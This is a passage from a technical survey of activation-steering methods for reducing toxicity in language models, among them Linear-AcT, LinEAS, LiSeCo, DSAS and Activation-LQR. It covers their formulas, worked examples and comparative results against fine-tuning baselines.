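A typical toxic activation of 2 moves to 0, the non-toxic mean. One at 3, one spread above the toxic mean, moves to 0.5, one spread above the non-toxic mean. So the map works as intended on toxic text. But an activation already at 0 moves to −1, two spreads below the non-toxic mean, and non-toxic text ends up with mean −1 and spread 0.25. Adding the mean difference instead gives $T(z) = z - 2$, which sends 0 to −2, four spreads below the non-toxic mean. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same objection to CAA, that a constant shift does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present.

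Linear-AcT has a partial safeguard for detoxification. It leaves unchanged any activation outside the range seen in the toxic examples. In the example, a few hundred toxic samples would range from about −1 to 5, so the rule would protect only non-toxic activations below −1, or about 2% of them. The rule also makes the map harder to store in the weights, since a linear layer cannot correct only some values.

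Because each layer's output feeds the next, Linear-AcT fits its maps in layer order. It fits the first map, reruns the examples with that map in place, fits the second, and so on. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the original value $z$ with the mapped value $T(z)$, giving $(1-\lambda)z + \lambda T(z)$.

At full strength, Linear-AcT lowered the share of continuations that a classifier rated toxic on 1,000 RTP prompts from 4.2% to 0.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% for Llama 3 8B. Steering moderately worsened performance on other text. Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 14.0 to 14.8, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Llama's perplexity rose by 0.5, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. When a language model judged toxicity instead, the toxic share of Gemma's continuations fell from 13.4% to 4.1%, a factor of 3.2 compared with 7.5 for the classifier.

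Matching the spread as well as the mean did not help reduce toxicity. A version that adds only the mean difference, fitted layer by layer in the same way, cut toxicity to 0.5% for Gemma and 1.4% for Llama, and raised Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity less than the full map did. The full map's advantage is that its best strength can be predicted. When Rodríguez and colleagues used both versions to make Gemma write about a given concept, the full map worked best at $\lambda \approx 1$, as the theory predicts, and the mean shift worked best at about 2.5.

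### Fitting all the maps together

Linear-AcT fits each layer's map without accounting for its effect on later layers. LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), from Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), uses maps of the same form but trains them jointly.

1. Run the non-toxic sentences through the original model and store their activations.
2. Run the toxic sentences through the model with a map $T(z) = \omega z + b$ after each chosen layer, starting from $\omega = 1$ and $b = 0$, which change nothing.
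3. For every activation value, sort the two lists, take the mean squared difference between values of equal rank, and add up the results over all layers. This is a sum of squared Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one distribution has to move to match another.
4. Backpropagate through the whole model to adjust $\omega$ and $b$, and return to step 2.

An optional penalty pulls each $\omega$ back towards 1 and each $b$ towards 0, so most maps change nothing. With Qwen 7B, Rodríguez and colleagues removed about as much toxicity by intervening on about 1% of the activation values as by intervening on all of them. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved slightly, which supports the view that much of a dense intervention is unnecessary.

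Joint training makes LinEAS slower to fit, taking 564 seconds on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI. But on Gemma 2 2B, the toxic share of RTP continuations was 0.7% with LinEAS and 1.6% with Linear-AcT, and on some models LinEAS matched an adapter trained with PPO. LinEAS maps also combine better than Linear-AcT maps. When the researchers trained separate maps for two subjects, such as "night" and "fishing", and applied one after the other, both subjects appeared in 19% of the texts with sparse LinEAS maps and in 1.3% with Linear-AcT.

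None of these methods backpropagates during generation, but two of them need gradients beforehand.

| Method | Examples | Where it acts | Tokens changed | Gradients beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | one prompt pair | one layer | the first few of the prompt | none |
| CAA | hundreds of pairs | one layer | all after the user's prompt | none |
| ITI | labelled texts | selected attention heads | the latest at each step | to fit the probes |
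| AurA | labelled sentences | neurons outside attention | all | none |
| Linear-AcT | two sets of sentences | attention or normalisation outputs | all | none |
| LinEAS | two sets of sentences | normalisation outputs | all | through the whole model |

All six apply the same formula whether or not the text is becoming toxic. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds to LinEAS a probe that adjusts the steering strength according to the activation.

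### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

Mean differences and probes mix everything that separates the two sets of examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a list of narrower directions to choose from. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

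Training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction $v_k$. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as insults.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, applied this to GPT-2 Small and the base model Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that others had already trained. To find toxic features they passed a string of profane and derogatory terms through the SAE and kept the features that were active on the most tokens. After discarding irrelevant ones by hand, they had between three and eight per layer. They then compared two interventions. Ablation sets the feature to zero, which removes only as much of it as is present. Constant steering subtracts the same amount from every token:

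$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha_k\, v_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5.

The test used 1,199 challenging RTP prompts and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Ablation lowered the average score by about 0.14 for GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma, less than DPO did in either model. Constant steering at high strengths beat DPO, ProFS and the other baselines. GPT-2's score was close to zero at a strength of 2, but nearly all of its output was incoherent from 1.5 upwards, so this hardly counts as detoxification. Steering worked better on Gemma, which scored 0.11 at a strength of 2.5 and, according to a language-model judge, wrote about as fluently as before. Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed little in either model, falling by at most about 6 points, so these benchmarks did not reflect GPT-2's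 loss of coherence.

A larger SAE dictionary made steering worse. Gemma's toxicity score averaged 0.06 higher with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the larger dictionary had split the toxic feature into several narrower ones. Subtracting all of these reduced the gap to 0.01. The researchers searched for features with a list of profanities, so the selection favours explicit language and might miss a feature for polite contempt. Goyal and colleagues also tried versions that steer only when a toxic feature is active.

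### Choosing heads by a causal test

ITI selects heads whose output predicts toxicity, but a head may predict toxicity without contributing to it. If insults are common in texts about politics, for example, a head that responds to politics will look like a toxicity detector, and shifting it would change the subject. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, try to exclude such heads with the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that a text would be toxic if the head carried the feature and non-toxic if it did not:

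$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z{=}1) = 1,\ Y(Z{=}0) = 0\big).$$

No one can observe both cases for the same text, so CausalDetox estimates a lower bound. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers, summarises the outputs of all the heads for text $i$ in 32 numbers $c_i$. These stand for influences that the heads share, such as topic and style. A linear model then predicts toxicity from the output $z_i$ of one head together with $c_i$, with coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and residual variance $\sigma^2$. The head's score is

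$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i \big(u_i^2 + 2\,u_i w_i\big), \qquad u_i = \beta \cdot (z_i - \bar z), \quad w_i = \gamma \cdot (c_i - \bar c).$$

The first term is large if the head helps predict toxicity after accounting for the shared influences. The second raises the score of heads whose contribution varies with those influences, so the influences still partly affect the ranking. CausalDetox steers the highest-scoring heads as ITI does, using the mean difference between toxic and non-toxic paraphrases.

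The word "causal" should be read with some caution, because the score is computed from recorded activations, without intervening on the heads. It also depends on the assumption that 32 numbers capture everything the heads have in common. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

The experiments compared ITI's and CausalDetox's ways of choosing attention heads on Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, mostly in instruction-tuned versions. The prompts came from three datasets. Two consist of machine-written and human-written hate speech that Vicuna 13B had paraphrased. The third, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites by people. CausalDetox had a lower Detoxify score than ITI in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On ParaDetox, Llama's score was 0.475 without steering, 0.379 with ITI and 0.364 with CausalDetox. Its perplexity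 was 13.0, 15.0 and 13.4, respectively.

The advantage is consistent but small. The 5.34% figure highlighted in the paper is a difference of 0.0534 on the scale from 0 to 1. It is the result for Qwen on ParaDetox, and the largest gap on that dataset. Several other gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing heads this way was also seven times as fast as training a probe for each head.

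Steering more heads at greater strength can remove nearly all toxicity, but it makes the text less fluent, even when the heads are better selected. With 72 heads and double the usual strength, Llama's toxicity score on ParaDetox fell to 0.01, but its perplexity rose to 30 and its fluency rating dropped from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 18 selected heads to raise their causal scores, which lowered Llama's toxicity on the machine-written hate speech from 0.25 to 0.22 without any steering.

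Two human raters judged 60 of Llama's outputs under each condition without knowing which method had produced each text. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the unmodified model, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between the two steering methods amounts to about one text in 60.

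## Steering computed afresh for each context

Adaptive steering methods measure the current activation and use the result to decide whether and how far to shift it, rather than applying the same shift or map to all text. Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo) computes the shift as the exact solution of a small optimisation problem. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) also gives LiSeCo a formal guarantee that fixed shifts lack, though it covers a probe's reading of the activations, not the toxicity of the text.

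### The allowed region and the smallest shift into it

LiSeCo needs a linear probe for each layer it controls. The probe for layer $t$ has a weight vector $W_t$ and turns an activation $x$ into a toxicity estimate between 0 and 1:

$$f_t(x) = \nu(W_t^\top x), \qquad \nu(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their probes on about 24,000 labelled Jigsaw comments. Training took two minutes per layer on one GPU. Probes on the middle layers classified about 90% of held-out comments correctly, and in a test on Llama, probes trained on only 250 examples did almost as well.

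The user chooses a range of acceptable estimates, from $\alpha^{\min}$ to $\alpha^{\max}$. The allowed region $\mathcal{X}_t$ contains all activations whose estimate lies in that range. For detoxification only the upper limit matters, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $W_t$.

Ideally, the program would choose the shifts $\theta_t$ for all layers together, making them as small as possible in total:

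$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_t \lVert \theta_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(x_t + \theta_t), \quad x_t + \theta_t \in \mathcal{X}_t.$$

This is hard because the layers $\ell_t$ are nonlinear and each shift changes all later activations. LiSeCo therefore ignores the link between layers. At each layer it takes the activation as it arrives, including the effects of earlier shifts, and solves

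$$\min_{\theta_t}\ \lVert \theta_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^{\min} \le \nu\big(W_t^\top (x_t + \theta_t)\big) \le \alpha^{\max}.$$

The relaxed problem still keeps every controlled layer within its limits, but the shifts may be larger than necessary. Suppose activations are single numbers, and an activation of 1 is acceptable at one layer, but the next layer triples it to 3, where the limit is 0. LiSeCo does nothing at the earlier layer and then shifts by −3 at the next, so the squared shifts sum to 9. Shifting by −0.9 at the earlier layer would leave only 0.3 to correct at the next, and the squared shifts would sum to 0.9.

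The relaxed problem has a closed-form solution. If the estimate is above the upper limit, then

$$\theta_t^* = \frac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max}) - W_t^\top x_t}{\lVert W_t \rVert^2}\, W_t, \qquad \nu^{-1}(\alpha) = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If it is below the lower limit, $\alpha^{\min}$ replaces $\alpha^{\max}$, and if it is within the range, the shift is zero. Cheng and Amo Alonso derive this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. There is also a shorter derivation. Because $\nu$ always increases, the upper limit on the estimate is equivalent to

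$$W_t^\top \theta_t \le -g, \qquad g = W_t^\top x_t - \nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max}) > 0.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $W_t^\top\theta_t \ge -\lVert W_t \rVert\,\lVert\theta_t\rVert$, so the shift must have length at least $g/\lVert W_t \rVert$. Only a shift in the direction opposite to $W_t$ can be that short, and the formula gives this shift.

For example, take a probe with $W = (3, 4)$, an activation $x = (1, 0.5)$ and an upper limit of 0.1.

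1. The dot product $W^\top x$ is 5, so the probe reads $\nu(5) \approx 0.993$, far above the limit.
2. The limit corresponds to $\nu^{-1}(0.1) = \ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.197$.
3. The squared length of $W$ is 25, so the shift is $\frac{-2.197-5}{25}\,(3, 4) \approx (-0.86, -1.15)$.
4. The new activation is about $(0.14, -0.65)$. Its dot product with $W$ is −2.197, and the probe reads exactly 0.1.

The final formula in the paper's appendix has $\nu$ instead of $\nu^{-1}$. Implementing it as printed would give a reading of 0.63 in this example.

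The further an activation is over the limit, the larger the shift. In this example, an activation that the probe scores at 0.5 needs a shift of length 0.44, and one scored at 0.993 needs a shift of 1.44. A strict limit also affects harmless text. At a limit of 0.01, which Cheng and Amo Alonso use in their main comparison, LiSeCo shifts an activation even if the probe gives it only a 5% chance of being toxic.

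Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider the reverse problem of minimizing the probe's estimate when the user fixes the length of the shift. The solution is a step of that length directly against $W_t$, which is the same for every activation. Adding a fixed vector is therefore optimal for limiting the disturbance to the model, while LiSeCo is optimal for limiting the probe's estimate.

LiSeCo's correction, like Linear-AcT's, can be written as an affine map, but it changes the activation only along $W_t$, whereas Linear-AcT rescales every activation value separately. Neither method needs matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic examples, which Cheng and Amo Alonso count as an advantage of LiSeCo. Linear-AcT works from two unpaired sets.

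### What the guarantee covers

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish between steering and control. Steering pushes activations in a promising direction without guaranteeing success, while control enforces a stated limit with a formal guarantee. By this definition, LiSeCo controls the probe's reading. They checked this by setting narrow target ranges between 0 and 1 for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and the readings fell within the chosen range every time. The algebra guarantees this result, so the test shows only that the code is correct.

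For the guarantee to extend to the text, the probe has to satisfy a much stronger condition. With $a$ for the toxicity score of the output, it is

$$f_t(x) = a\big(\ell_T \circ \cdots \circ \ell_{t+1}(x)\big) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that limiting the probe's reading also limits the output's score if the probe predicts that score exactly for every possible activation, but they expect this condition to hold rarely. A linear probe is unlikely to reproduce the effect of dozens of nonlinear layers. The model also samples each token at random, so one activation does not determine the finished text.

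Most users would accept a weaker guarantee, for instance that at most 10% of texts are toxic when the limit is 0.1. This requires the probe's estimates to be correct on average for the activations that LiSeCo produces. But the probe was trained on unmodified activations, and LiSeCo moves them into regions that the training data may not cover.

The shift can also bring the probe's score within the limit without removing the cause of the toxicity. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, toxicity affected only the first, yet the best probe had weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. When LiSeCo shifts an activation against this probe, $0.64/1.64 \approx 39\%$ of the drop in $W^\top x$ comes from the second coordinate. The score then meets the limit, although the toxic coordinate has moved only 61% of the required distance.

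### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 version of the paper tested LiSeCo on the base models Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Pythia. Human raters scored each text's naturalness from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. The fine-tuning baseline was the instruction-tuned version of Llama or Mistral, since Pythia has no instruction-tuned version.

LiSeCo reduced toxicity and kept the text fairly natural, though stricter limits made it less natural, most noticeably for Mistral. With a limit of 0.01, it reduced Llama's toxicity about as much as instruction tuning did. Overall, the instruction-tuned models had the best combination of low toxicity and high naturalness. The analysis of probe scores used small samples of 25 to 37 continuations per model, because it covered only those that would have been toxic without steering.

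Activation Addition did badly in this 2024 comparison, often repeating "nesses" endlessly, but the results understate what it can do. The settings shown used strengths of 3, 9 and 15 at the sixth layer. When Cheng and Amo Alonso later searched over more layers and strengths, they found that strength 1 at layer 15 gave readable text.

Lower limits in LiSeCo led to fewer toxic texts, as intended, but the share of toxic texts stayed below the limit only for Mistral. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and those of an outside toxicity classifier was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and an insignificant 0.06 for Pythia. The probes' accuracy on held-out comments followed the opposite order, at 86.0% for Mistral, 87.2% for Llama and 89.6% for Pythia. High accuracy on existing comments is therefore poor evidence that a probe will recognise toxicity in text the model is writing. LiSeCo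 itself may have caused part of the weak agreement, since the correlations include steered texts, whose probe scores it had lowered.

LiSeCo increased the time per token from 0.113 to 0.132 seconds for Llama (17%), from 0.095 to 0.109 for Pythia (15%) and from 0.157 to 0.169 for Mistral (8%). Activation Addition took 0.118 seconds on Llama. Most of LiSeCo's delay probably comes from interrupting the model's normal processing at each layer, so better software could reduce it. The added arithmetic is too small to explain the delay. With 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, LiSeCo needs about half a million operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

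### The current version

The current version of the paper tests Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and steers every layer from the eighth onwards. It replaces the human ratings with perplexity under Qwen2.5 3B, and scores toxicity with the RoBERTa classifier, which, like the probes, was trained on Jigsaw comments.

Without steering, each model gave toxic continuations for about 300 of 1,000 prompts. On those prompts, Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with Linear-AcT, Activation Addition and instruction-tuned models prompted to avoid harmful content. LiSeCo removed about as much toxicity as the other methods and had the lowest perplexity. It reduced negative sentiment more than any of the other methods, again with the lowest perplexity.

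Choosing prompts because their unsteered continuations were toxic makes every method look better than it is. If the continuations are sampled randomly, some prompts produced a toxic one by chance, and a second unsteered sample would also have been less toxic. This affects all the methods in the same way, so it distorts the size of the reductions more than the ranking.

A further test avoided this problem by using all 1,000 prompts. The share of toxic texts fell steadily as the target was lowered from 0.99 to 0.01, so the target gives graded control over toxicity. But even the strictest setting left some toxic texts, when every controlled activation was classified as almost certainly harmless. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a property can be linearly readable without being linearly controllable.

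The dial had a wider range for sentiment than for toxicity, and the labels may be the reason. The sentiment data contained many intermediate scores, whereas nearly all the toxicity labels were close to 0 or 1. A probe trained on few borderline cases has little basis for distinguishing 0.3 from 0.6. If this explanation is right, graded toxicity ratings would give better probes than yes-or-no labels.

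On prompts whose continuations were already harmless, LiSeCo barely changed toxicity or perplexity. The other methods also left toxicity low but tended to raise perplexity, though Linear-AcT raised it less than the rest. This comparison is the best evidence for the adaptive design, because most text in ordinary use needs no correction.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also used LiSeCo to make the models continue English prompts in Spanish. This tests whether the method transfers to an attribute other than toxicity. A language classifier assigned the continuations an average probability of being Spanish of 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.92 for Gemma. Controlling only the middle layer of Llama reduced this to 0.78. Controlling all layers, including the first eight, did not improve the result for Llama or Mistral and raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5 for Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 for Mistral.

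The probes for this task learned from translated sentences, but in the published examples LiSeCo also worked on poems, European Parliament speeches and computer code. Gemma usually wrote several words of English before switching languages. It added Portuguese comments to a line of code, so its probe had apparently learned something broader than Spanish.

Cheng and Amo Alonso did not test a decoding-time filter in either version of the paper. They write that LiSeCo adds little computation compared with FUDGE and PPLM and gives stronger and more reliable control, but they ran neither method. They also compare LiSeCo only mathematically with ReFT, which learns edits to the prompt's activations. The current version has no latency figures, so the 2024 measurements are still their only ones.

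### Scaling a fixed method by context

LiSeCo's probe determines both the direction and the size of the shift. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) separates the two. It takes any existing steering map $T$ and adds a gate $h$, a probe that estimates how toxic the current activation $x$ is:

$$x \leftarrow \big(1 - h(x)\big)\,x + h(x)\,T(x).$$

A gate value of 0.02 moves the activation 2% of the way to its steered value. DSAS trains the gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral control sentences, averaging their activations over all tokens because the individual words aren't labelled. To avoid fitting noise in such a small sample, DSAS first reduces the activations to their five main directions of variation.

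With a fixed steering vector, the gate limits the size of the shift, whereas LiSeCo does not. In the example with $W = (3, 4)$, activations with $W^\top x = 5$ and $W^\top x = 10$ both have readings above 0.99, so a gate would shift them by almost the same amount. LiSeCo would move the first 1.44 units and the second 2.44. The gate is therefore less likely to push an activation far from anything the model has encountered, but it doesn't guarantee any particular reading afterwards.

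DSAS can also train the gate together with the LinEAS maps, using an extra term in the training objective that penalises any change to the control sentences. Without this term, the gate stays close to 1 for all text because nothing discourages unnecessary steering.

The experiments compared DSAS with three other conditional methods. CAST switches steering on when an activation is similar enough to a reference direction. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that computes a different steering vector for each activation and leaves harmless ones nearly unchanged. MERA is the most similar to LiSeCo because it shifts an activation in proportion to its distance from a probe's boundary. The table shows the toxicity of replies to TET prompts, in percent. For each method, the researchers considered only settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, and chose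 the one with the lowest toxicity.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS with jointly trained gate | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
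| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding the gate helped in all nine combinations of method and model, mainly by allowing stronger steering overall without degrading harmless text. The table does not include LiSeCo, but MERA and ITI also push activations across a probe's boundary, and toxicity was a fifth to a third lower with MERA than with ITI. Adaptive steering is not always better, though, since CAA, which adds the same vector everywhere, did about as well as MERA.

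### Feedback across layers

Engineers often control machines with a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which reacts to the current error, to the sum of past errors and to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea to the layers of a language model. The error $r(k)$ at layer $k$ is the average activation of non-toxic example texts minus that of toxic ones, measured after the program has steered the earlier layers. The steering vector is

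$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big).$$

If the error along one coordinate is 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers, gains of $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.05$ and $K_d = 0.01$ give a shift of $1 + 0.3 - 0.01 = 1.29$ at the third layer. Adding only the mean difference would give a shift of 1. The second term, which sums the errors from earlier layers, corrects an error that persists from layer to layer, and the last term reduces the overshoot that this sum can cause.

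PID steering computes its vectors before generation, from averages over example texts. It then applies the same vectors to every prompt, so it adapts across layers but not across contexts. Its stability theory likewise covers the average error over the example texts, not the error on each individual text.

Nguyen and colleagues report that PID steering lowered the toxic share of RTP continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama 3 8B. The mean-only version of Linear-AcT, which PID steering extends, lowered it to 0.7% and 1.2%, respectively. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between runs.

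Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, did not find the same advantage. PID steering was slightly worse than the mean-only version on Gemma (a toxic share of 0.9% against 0.5%) and equal to it on Llama. On Qwen2.5 14B, neither method lowered the toxic share below the 3.3% measured without steering.

Skifstad and colleagues propose Activation-LQR, a four-step method named after the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical control method. It measures each activation as it arises and, unlike LiSeCo, also accounts in advance for the later layers.

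1. At each layer $k$, compute the mean difference between non-toxic and toxic examples. Its direction is the unit vector $v_k$ and its length is $\mu_k$. Set the target for $v_k^\top z_k$, where $z_k$ is the current activation, to $\lambda\mu_k$, with one strength $\lambda$ for all layers.
2. Approximate each layer near the average non-toxic activation by a matrix $A_k$ of derivatives, the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the layer's input affects its output.
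3. Choose matrices $Q_k$, which penalise missing the target, and $R_k$, which penalise large shifts. Then work backwards from $S = Q$ at the last layer:
$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k) + Q_k.$$
4. During generation, add to the output of each layer
$$u_k = \big(\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top z_k\big)\, K_k v_k.$$

The matrix $S_k$ summarises the total penalty that a deviation at layer $k$ will incur over the remaining layers. In the earlier example of a layer that triples its input, this kind of calculation favours the small early shift over the large late one. Step 2 needs derivatives only once, so the method is gradient-free at inference. It also takes little computation to run, because $K_k v_k$ is a fixed vector and each layer needs only one dot product and one addition.

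Skifstad and colleagues prove that the smallest shift reaching the target runs along $v_k$. This is LiSeCo's theorem with an exact target instead of a range. The difference affects harmless text because LiSeCo does not change acceptable activations, whereas the formula in step 4 moves an activation back toward the target if it is more strongly non-toxic than the target.

The method assumes that each layer's Jacobian is roughly the same for all activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the main directions of different Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1 in the early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. A second theorem bounds how much the errors from this assumption can add up, and measured errors stayed below the bound in 10 test runs. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, the bound applies to activations and not to text.

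Activation-LQR lowered the toxic share of RTP continuations from between 3% and 5% to 0.2% for Gemma and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. With 5,000 texts per model, 0.1% is about six. Skifstad and colleagues describe the effect on perplexity as minimal. Perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.8 for Qwen2.5 32B, but the rise from 9.0 to 12.3 for Gemma is not minimal. They criticise LiSeCo for treating layers separately and making large shifts, but they did not test it, so it is unclear whether looking ahead improves on LiSeCo in practice.

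### Choosing which tokens to steer

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the size of the shift fixed and varies which tokens receive it, whereas the methods so far vary the size. The user sets the share of tokens to steer, for example 30%, which allows a fair comparison between different ways of choosing them. The steering direction comes from the sparse autoencoder features that respond most to toxic text.

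The simpler of their two gates, CFP (Contrastive Feature Projection), steers a token if its activation is further towards the toxic side than a threshold, which they calibrate to meet the budget. It has no memory, so it treats a single harsh word in a friendly passage like a word in a long hostile one. CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering) also takes the preceding tokens into account. It measures how far the activation falls short of a target, $e_t$, updates a running average $\bar e_t$ of this shortfall, and steers with probability

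$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar e_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $p_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$ and $\kappa_i = \beta = 0.2$, the first token with a shortfall of 1 has a 44% chance of being steered. If the next token is back on target, its chance is 33%. If the shortfall continues, the chance rises to 53% by the fifth token.

Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this feedback settles instead of oscillating if the gains are within certain limits. The proof assumes that steering one token changes the alignment of the next by a constant amount on average, which is only approximately true of real models. The running average reduces the remaining shortfall but doesn't eliminate it, because it gives old errors less and less weight.

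In tests on two base models, CFP and CLABS changed the models' behaviour more than other gates with the same budget and preserved fluency better. CLABS's advantage was largest at small budgets. In the toxicity tests, two judges preferred text from both gates to unsteered text on instruction-following at every budget.

A budget makes an experiment fair but suits detoxification less well in practice. Even when text is exactly on target and has no shortfall, CLABS still steers its tokens with probability $p_0$. LiSeCo and DSAS, by contrast, can leave a harmless reply almost untouched and correct every token of a hostile one.

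### Scoring the text instead of a probe

All these methods judge toxicity from activations. TIDE, the method of Saglam and Kalogerias, instead judges the text that the model actually writes, and estimates from noisy copies of the prompt's embeddings how to change them. With $h(e)$ for the toxicity score of a continuation from the embeddings $e$, the textbook form of such an estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[h(e + \sigma\epsilon_i) - h(e)\big]\,\epsilon_i,$$

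where the $\epsilon_i$ are random noise vectors and $\sigma$ is a small step size. Noise that makes the continuation more toxic gets a positive weight, and the program then moves the embeddings the opposite way.

The estimate is imprecise because prompts have so many dimensions, about 49,000 for a typical RTP prompt of 12 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding. Even if the score changed linearly with the embeddings, an estimate from 100 noisy copies would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.045 with the true gradient. That is still ten times the typical value for a random direction, so repeated steps can make progress. Real scores also vary between sampled continuations, which adds noise.

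TIDE does not rely on a probe, so a toxic text gets a low reading only if the scorer misses it. But TIDE has to generate and score many continuations for each prompt, so it takes about 9 seconds per prompt, while LiSeCo adds about 0.02 seconds per token.

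## Direct comparisons of toxicity removed and computing cost

Toxicity scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models, prompts and judges differ. Ranking steering, fine-tuning and filtering requires experiments that test different kinds of methods under the same conditions. Two experiments from 2025 come close to this. One compares steering with reinforcement learning on four models, and reinforcement learning did best on hard prompts. The other compares decoding-time filters with reinforcement learning, mainly on GPT-2 Large. It has no clear winner because many of its scores come from papers that used older versions of Perspective.

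### Steering and PPO on the same four models

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted LinEAS, their jointly trained steering maps, to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. They gave other steering methods the same comments and added a much stronger competitor, a LoRA adapter trained with PPO. Its reward came from the same RoBERTa classifier that scored the final test. The adapter was small, with rank 2 and 0.5 to 2 million parameters, and it changed only the attention matrices. They tuned PPO's settings for the lowest validation toxicity at a perplexity close to that of LinEAS.

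The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier flagged as toxic, along with perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Method | Toxic, RTP (%) | Toxic, TET (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | none | 3.0 | 23.1 | 13.7 | 61.0 |
| | CAA, all layers | 1.2 | 5.8 | 19.3 | 37.7 |
| | LinEAS | 1.1 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 60.0 |
| | PPO | 1.1 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 60.8 |
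| Gemma 2 2B | none | 4.0 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| | CAA, all layers | 0.8 | 2.4 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| | LinEAS | 0.7 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 52.2 |
| | PPO | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.4 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | none | 4.3 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 48.3 |
| | CAA, all layers | 0.1 | 0.3 | over 1,000 | 23.1 |
| | LinEAS | 2.3 | 12.1 | 8.4 | 48.1 |
| | PPO | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 7B | none | 3.9 | 25.2 | 10.7 | 74.3 |
| | CAA, all layers | 1.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 | 48.6 |
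| | LinEAS | 1.9 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 73.6 |
| | PPO | 1.3 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 74.1 |

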